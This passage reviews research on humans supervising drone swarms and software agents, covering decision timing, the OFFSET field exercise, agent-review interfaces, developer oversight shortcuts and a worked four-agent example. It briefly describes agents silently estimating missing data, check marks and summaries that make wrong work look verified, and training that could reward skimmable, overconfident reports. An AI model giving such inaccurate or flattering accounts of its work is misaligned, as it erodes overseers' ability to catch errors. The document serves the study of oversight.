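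2. **At 30%, check whether the leader is the best known target.** If it isn't, don't decide for it. Keep building up the better target, and abandon the leader only if it is clearly poor and about to win.
3. **If the leader is the best known target, consider what could still change.** Wait if much of the area is unexplored or a promising target has had few visits, as long as the likely gain is greater than the cost. Set a time to look again, because the case for waiting gets weaker when nothing new turns up.
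4. **If there is no good reason to wait, commit.** With the operator-dependent model, every further second is lost. With the bias-reducing model, the collective will probably make the same choice by itself, so a different collective that is about to make a mistake should come first.
5. **In a close race, commit as soon as the better target reaches 30%.** This is where a decide command is most likely to change the result.
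6. **Allow for delay and deadlines.** Act on the support expected when the command arrives, and work out the latest safe time for each target in advance.

An evaluator can look for these signs that an operator's timing is poor:

| Pattern in the log | Possible problem | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Decide commands always follow within seconds of 30% support | Too early | Whether the operator slows down when a better target is catching up |
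| Deciding for a target while a better one is on the map | Too early | Whether another collective was heading for the better one, or a deadline was close |
| Reruns without the command often find and choose a better target | Too early | How much longer those reruns took |
| A collective moves to a poor target while a better one has over 30% support | Too late | Whether the operator was dealing with a more urgent problem |
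| An operator-dependent collective stays above 30% with no new discoveries | Too late | Whether the operator was sending commands elsewhere |
| Another collective takes the target first | Too late | Which collective had the better alternative |

A single bad outcome is weak evidence of bad timing. In the earlier example, an operator is right to commit after one minute, even though there is a 17% chance that another minute would have revealed a better target. The timing needs correcting only if a better target appears in clearly more than 17% of reruns with the extra minute, or if the delay would have done less harm than the operator assumed.

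## Applying the findings to field swarms and teams of software agents

Most of the evidence so far comes from beginners supervising simulated drones that made one kind of choice, for which the software had the correct answer. Field robots also break down and lose contact. Software agents, which use a language model to plan and carry out tasks such as writing code, produce work that someone has to examine to know how good it is.

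### One commander and about a hundred robots

The best field evidence comes from OFFSET, a programme in which the US defence research agency DARPA tested robot swarms at military training sites built to resemble towns. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied two commanders who shared the job of directing one team's swarm at the final exercise in November 2021. The swarm, made up of small ground robots and several models of drone, searched for printed tags that stood for clues, bombs, hostile people and a high-value target. Some tags could put a robot out of action until a "medic" revived it.

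A central program, the dispatcher, sent these robots their tasks, so they did not choose between targets as a collective does. Before a mission, the team prepared a plan whose phases began on the commander's signal. The commander could also order extra tasks, such as surveying a building, and either name the robots or let the dispatcher pick suitable ones nearby. Each robot then planned its own route. In an account from Oregon State University, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes minor adjustments.

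The commander wore a virtual reality headset that showed every robot in a three-dimensional model of the site. Robots with the same task had the same shade, and pointing at a robot brought up its battery level, connection and current task. The display therefore combined information about groups with information about individual robots, which neither of the main displays in the target-selection experiments did.

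The paper has "100" in its title, but its results support a claim about one person commanding roughly that many vehicles only if virtual ones count. On the main days, the team had 81 to 93 physical robots and added between 30 and 125 virtual ones. On 16 November, one commander sent out 74 different physical robots in the first 35 minutes. The shift's total reached 103 after the team added 30 virtual vehicles, but the vehicles were not all active at once. The next day, the same commander had more than 100 vehicles working at once, all virtual. The largest physical swarm, with 140 robots, had two commanders, who divided the site between them. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* describes a different system at the same exercise. Its designers wanted to find out whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles.

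### What overloaded the commanders

Adams and colleagues estimated workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. On their scale from 0 to 100, 60 or more counts as overload and 25 or less as underload. Over twelve shifts, they collected 12,181 usable estimates, averaging 46.6. None showed underload and 377 showed overload, or about 31 minutes in total. The paper gives the overload share as 3.2%, but 377 out of 12,181 is 3.1%. The 3.2% seems to come from dividing by the number of normal estimates instead of the total.

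The longest episodes show what made the job hard:

| Episode | Length | What the commander was doing |
|---|---|---|
| 17 November, 12:44 | 4 min 15 s | Trying to issue tasks while the network and software kept failing |
| 16 November, 10:43 | 3 min 35 s | Working out which robots were active, out of action or short of battery |
| 16 November, 10:23 | 2 min 10 s | Sending out more robots while others blocked one another's routes |

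The longest one began while the team was restarting the system with only 30 virtual vehicles, so swarm size can't explain it. The commander had to find out what was wrong and repeat work that should have succeeded the first time. Similarly, the other commander felt "red lined" when it was no longer safe to let the dispatcher choose the robots. The dispatcher mixed real and virtual vehicles, and launching a real drone by mistake could have endangered people in the launch area. So the commander had to pick the virtual ones by hand, and lost the main advantage of supervising a group.

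While visitors watched the first 35 minutes of the shift on 16 November, 16% of the estimates showed overload, compared with 5% for the rest of the shift. The commander was busier during that time but also reported much more stress, which raises heart and breathing rates. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm sometimes estimated heavy physical work when the commander was not moving much.

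The estimates have other weaknesses. An eye tracker would not fit with the headset, so the researchers used an average from a model of a different task for visual workload. The noise meter failed during every shift, and they replaced the missing readings with random values from a typical range. The commanders' own ratings averaged 33 out of 100, well below the estimates. The 3.1% figure is therefore rough, although the link between overload and technical trouble also fits the researchers' notes on what happened.

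Both commanders had helped to develop the system and used its interface for three to eight hours a week. Other team members changed batteries, revived drones, watched for safety problems and ran the dispatcher. The study also measured workload rather than the quality of decisions, and had no run without a commander for comparison. The target-selection experiments had that baseline but did not involve the practical problems of working in the field.

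### How many robots one person can watch

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can supervise at a required level of performance. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) note in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* that fan-out varies too much with the task, the interface and the robots' behaviour to have a universal limit. The OFFSET results fit this, since a commander could be comfortable with 90 working robots but overloaded by 30 that did not respond.

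Participants in the study by Kaduk and colleagues found larger groups of robots more difficult, but they also reported more flow with most of these groups than with a single robot. Flow is the feeling of being absorbed in a task that is neither boring nor overwhelming. Time also seemed to pass faster with any group than with one robot. Neither measure differed significantly between groups of different sizes. Having too little to watch may therefore also be a problem, especially on long shifts.

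In the field, the number of working robots can change from minute to minute. Hunt and colleagues tested the effect of such changes on 34 people recruited online. Participants watched seven-second clips of coloured drones flying across a map. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7. The researchers compared clips in which the swarm had grown or shrunk since the previous clip with clips in which it had stayed the same size.

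| Change from the previous clip | Workload | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 4 more drones | Same or lower | No clear pattern |
| 2 or 4 fewer drones | Same or higher | No clear pattern |
| 8 or 12 more drones | No clear difference | Lower |
| 8 or 12 fewer drones | No clear difference | Higher |

Hunt and colleagues suggest that small increases let people adjust gradually to the work, while some of the earlier strain persists after small decreases. They also report support for a third hypothesis, that larger jumps would move workload further from the baseline. But their graphs contradict this, since the workload differences disappeared after large jumps. The paper gives no significance tests, and its seven-second clips involve no commands or decisions. For designers, the most useful finding is that accuracy dropped after a large increase. If a medic revives 12 drones at once, the display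 could bring them back in smaller groups, or at least mark the new arrivals.

### When a mistake can hurt someone

A poor choice in the target-selection task loses a few points, but in a disaster it may mean missing a survivor who appears only as a faint heat signal. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a review of the ethics of drone swarms in crisis management, mainly recommends that displays make uncertainty visible by showing conflicting data and doubtful areas instead of blending them into one score or colour. The green target symbols in the earlier experiments do blend them, so a shade based on two visits looks as certain as one based on sixteen.

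Longo also warns that blame tends to fall on the operator nearest the system, even when others caused the failure. In OFFSET, for example, some older drones began to fall in strong winds just after launch on 17 November, while the interface was receiving no positions. The commander could start recalling them only after restoring the connection. A log that recorded the launch order but not the missing data would make the commander look careless. Longo recommends logs that record the reasons available at the time, and reviews that separate overload from deliberate violations and from reasonable disagreement about the rules.

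Longo is also concerned about software that takes over tasks when sensors suggest that the operator is overloaded. Employers could use the sensor data to judge staff, and operators may not understand why control has shifted. Longo's review includes no experiment, so it can't show how common these risks are. The OFFSET data add a practical objection, which is that an algorithm that mistakes stress for overload could take control away just when an operator is alert and coping.

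### People checking software agents

People who supervise software agents usually check a piece of work instead of choosing between targets. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

In the first study, people ran three tasks at once and could watch, correct or take over from the agent. Even so, 16 of the 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result. One task was to calculate the savings from annual aquarium passes. In six of the twelve attempts at this task, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed.

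The second study compared three summaries of finished work: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a text with citations, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People correctly judged 57% of the answers with the flowchart, 63% with the text and 77% with the list. When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly least often with the flowchart, at 39%. Several participants accepted wrong answers because the steps looked reasonable. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the comparison is only suggestive.

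For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the list of requirements and assumptions, with each item linked to the relevant text and screenshots. New participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the agent's usual record. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Usual record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
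| Wrong answers spotted | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time | 233 s | 221 s |
| Average time when spotting a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages and averages in the paper. People found no more errors with the new interface than with the usual record. Their accuracy was slightly higher because they rejected two fewer correct answers. They found errors about 40 seconds faster, but they were also more confident when they missed one. All these differences are uncertain because the study had only 12 participants.

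One likely reason for the misplaced confidence is that the interface put a green check mark beside each requirement the agent had recorded as met, even if that record was wrong. The Simple display for drone collectives carried the same risk, because a clear symbol can make a weak judgement look reliable.

In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) obtained better results on a narrower task. Their interface shows several agents as workers at desks and sorts each one's activity into timelines, files and commands. Eight people answered questions about recordings of finished work, such as how long a step took or which file the agent produced, with AgentGUI and with an existing dashboard. They took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard, and their accuracy was 93% compared with 80%. They also reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with AgentGUI. Part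 of the accuracy gain comes from one participant, who scored only 50% with the dashboard, while the other seven averaged about 84%.

Finding a fact is easier than judging whether an agent's work is right, which may explain why AgentGUI improved accuracy more than Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' interface did. Neither result shows how well someone could direct several agents while they work, and Zhao and colleagues name live steering of many agents as a topic for future research.

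AgentGUI can also give some of the checking to another agent. In a separate test, a "manager" model checked whether smaller models had produced 15 required files and told them to continue if any were missing. One round of checking raised completion from 10% to 26% for the smallest model and from 92% to 98% for the largest. The scoring covered only whether the files were present, so a person would still have to judge their contents.

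### How developers supervise agents at work

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025. The developers supervised mostly before and after the agent's work, by setting limits, agreeing a plan with the agent and reviewing the result. They rarely watched an agent as it worked. When an agent went wrong midway, some found it more reliable to stop it and start again with better instructions than to correct it.

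To save time on reviews, they used four shortcuts:

- treating the agent's plan as an accurate description of what it did
- taking passed tests as proof that the code was correct
- skimming the code or the agent's summary for anything odd
- trusting the agent when they did not know the subject themselves

The last shortcut is the most worrying, because developers check least where they are least able to notice a mistake. But interviews can't show how often any of these shortcuts causes developers to miss a fault. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most participants gave agents small tasks. Zhao and colleagues describe agents that run for hours or days, and watching those agents as they work may be more important.

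### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the way companies build and use agents weakens the people who are supposed to supervise them. Their argument has four steps:

1. Agents produce more plans, actions and results than a person can check, and they repeatedly ask for permission.
2. People get tired of the requests and approve them without looking closely.
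3. As agents do more of the work, people get less practice and lose the skills they would need to spot a serious mistake.
4. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, training may reward agents for confident summaries that are easy to skim, which weakens checking further.

The third step is an idea that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as the "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

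The best reply is that people adapt by checking different things. An OFFSET commander doesn't steer each drone, and a developer with good tests and firm limits on what an agent can do doesn't need to read every step. Better tools can also make the remaining checks faster, as AgentGUI did. Mitchell and colleagues answer that agents take actions, while earlier tools such as search engines only returned results for people to judge. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adapt, and that explanations can lead people to trust a wrong answer.

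The reply works best when the check is independent of the agent. A test that a person wrote can fail even if the agent's summary sounds convincing. The agent's own plans, summaries and check marks can't provide that protection, and the study with the green check marks suggests they may make people too confident. The first two steps of the argument are therefore plausible wherever approval depends mainly on the agent's own account.

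Evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research into older forms of automation and on studies of tasks such as essay writing. They also cite the developer interview study, which Passi co-wrote, so the two papers are not independent. Testing the third step would require following the same supervisors for months, which none of the agent studies described here did.

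### Comparing the settings

Four features of the work determine how much of the earlier advice applies:

| | Simulated collectives | OFFSET swarm | Software agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do options have a visible value? | Yes, as a shade of green | Partly, since tags identify objects but the commander sets priorities | Rarely, because someone has to examine the work |
| Can the operator count support? | Yes | No, the robots carry out tasks and don't vote | Only if several agents do the same task |
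| Can the operator undo an action? | Yes, except a decide command | The commander can stop or recall a robot, but can't undo a crash | Often for code, but not for a payment or a message |
| Does the work pause for approval? | Only with the operator-dependent model | Before each phase of the plan | Depends on the system and its settings |

#### What probably carries over

**Interfaces should show an overview first, with details on request.** The target-selection operators did well with group symbols and information windows, and the OFFSET commander could point at a robot for details. Participants in the browser-agent studies asked for a similar arrangement. The overview has to show what matters for the decision. For software agents, a list of requirements and assumptions is probably more useful than a diagram of steps.

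A preview of an action's consequences is most valuable when nobody can undo the action. Previews are easier to make for software than for a swarm, because a software agent can often run a change on a copy of the data and show exactly what would happen. The drone experiments did not show that previews improve choices, so the case for them rests mainly on their greater accuracy in software.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest logging whether people spend less time on reviews while approving just as often, and whether they ask for more evidence when the stakes are higher. They acknowledge that such logs are a form of workplace surveillance. As with information windows, a count of clicks is of little use unless the log also shows what the person could have found.

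**A baseline without a supervisor.** Like the drone researchers, a company should compare results with and without human supervision before it credits the reviewers.

#### What does not

The 30% and 50% thresholds apply only to members that recruit one another. For software agents, one of the 17 developers used agreement as a check, giving the same prompt to two agents and trusting the result more if they agreed. This can be weaker evidence than agreement between scouts in a bee swarm, because scouts inspect a site for themselves, while two agents may share a model, its training and its blind spots. If each agent misses a certain kind of fault 20% of the time, both miss it 4% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but 20% of the time when they always miss the same faults.

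Gaps measured in seconds don't carry over to teams of software agents either. A collective may move within a minute of reaching 30% support, while a finished piece of code can usually wait. A long delay before approval may mean that the developer read the code carefully or was away.

The advice to add support for a good option instead of ruling out a bad one depends on how members of a collective switch between options. This advice has no clear equivalent for a single coding agent, and the developers who preferred to restart an agent did the opposite.

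### An example with four coding agents

The following example applies these findings, but the procedure has not been tested. A developer at an online shop supervises four coding agents, each working on a separate copy of the code.

The number of agents a developer should run depends on how long a careful review takes, and it falls when the work gets harder. Suppose an agent works for 30 minutes and the result takes 6 minutes to review, which makes a cycle of 36 minutes. Reviewing four agents' work takes 24 minutes and leaves 12 for questions and problems. Six agents would fill the whole cycle. With eight, the reviews would take 48 minutes, so each agent would wait 12 minutes or the developer would have to rush.

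Before work begins, the developer gives each agent a small task, writes down what a correct result must do, and checks the tests. No agent has permission to change the live customer database, and this limit works even when the developer is tired or busy.

**What to show.** The main screen has one row per agent:

| Agent | Task | State | What the developer needs to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fix a rounding error at checkout | Finished, tests passed | Review at the next break |
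| B | Add a search filter | Working | Nothing |
| C | Replace the payment software | Working on a file that A has changed | Decide whose change comes first |
| D | Remove duplicate customer records | Waiting | Approve or reject 1,240 deletions |

Opening a row shows the requirements, the agent's assumptions, the changed code and the test results. The screen labels anything that comes only from the agent's own account. It shows a check mark only for a test that has run, and a question mark if there is no evidence either way.

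**When to interrupt.** Agent D can do no harm while it waits, so its request should appear at the developer's next break, or immediately if other work depends on it. The conflict between A and C should interrupt the developer, since every further minute may add code that one of them has to redo. This conflict resembles two collectives heading for the same target. An agent that tries to exceed its limits should stop at once and alert the developer. Progress reports should never interrupt, and finished work can wait for a batch review.

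**When to approve.** Agent A's change is small and easy to reverse. The developer reads the changed lines, tries a few prices that the tests don't cover, and approves it.

Agent D's request needs more care. The agent has run the deletion on a copy of the database, and all the tests have passed. Its list of assumptions includes "same name and address means same customer". Before looking at the agent's examples, the developer writes down what would make two records different people, such as a father and son with the same name. Mitchell and colleagues recommend committing in advance like this, because people judge less independently once they have seen a system's answer.

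The developer then opens 20 of the 1,240 pairs at random and finds that three of them belong to different people. At that rate, the deletion would remove about 186 real customers, so the developer rejects it. The tests passed only because the test data contained no such families.

A sample this small can't rule out rarer mistakes. If 1% of the pairs were wrong, a random sample of 20 would contain no errors about 82% of the time. For the corrected version, the developer therefore asks the agent to hide the duplicates for 30 days instead of deleting them, so the shop can restore a record if a customer complains.

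To test whether a developer's supervision works, a colleague can add 20 known faults to finished work on a test copy once a month, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, and count how many the developer catches. If the count falls from, say, 16 in the first month to 9 in the sixth and reviews have also become shorter, the developer may have too many agents or too many requests to approve. If the count falls but reviews take as long as before, the planted faults may have been harder, or the developer may have become less familiar with the code and need to write some of it without an agent.
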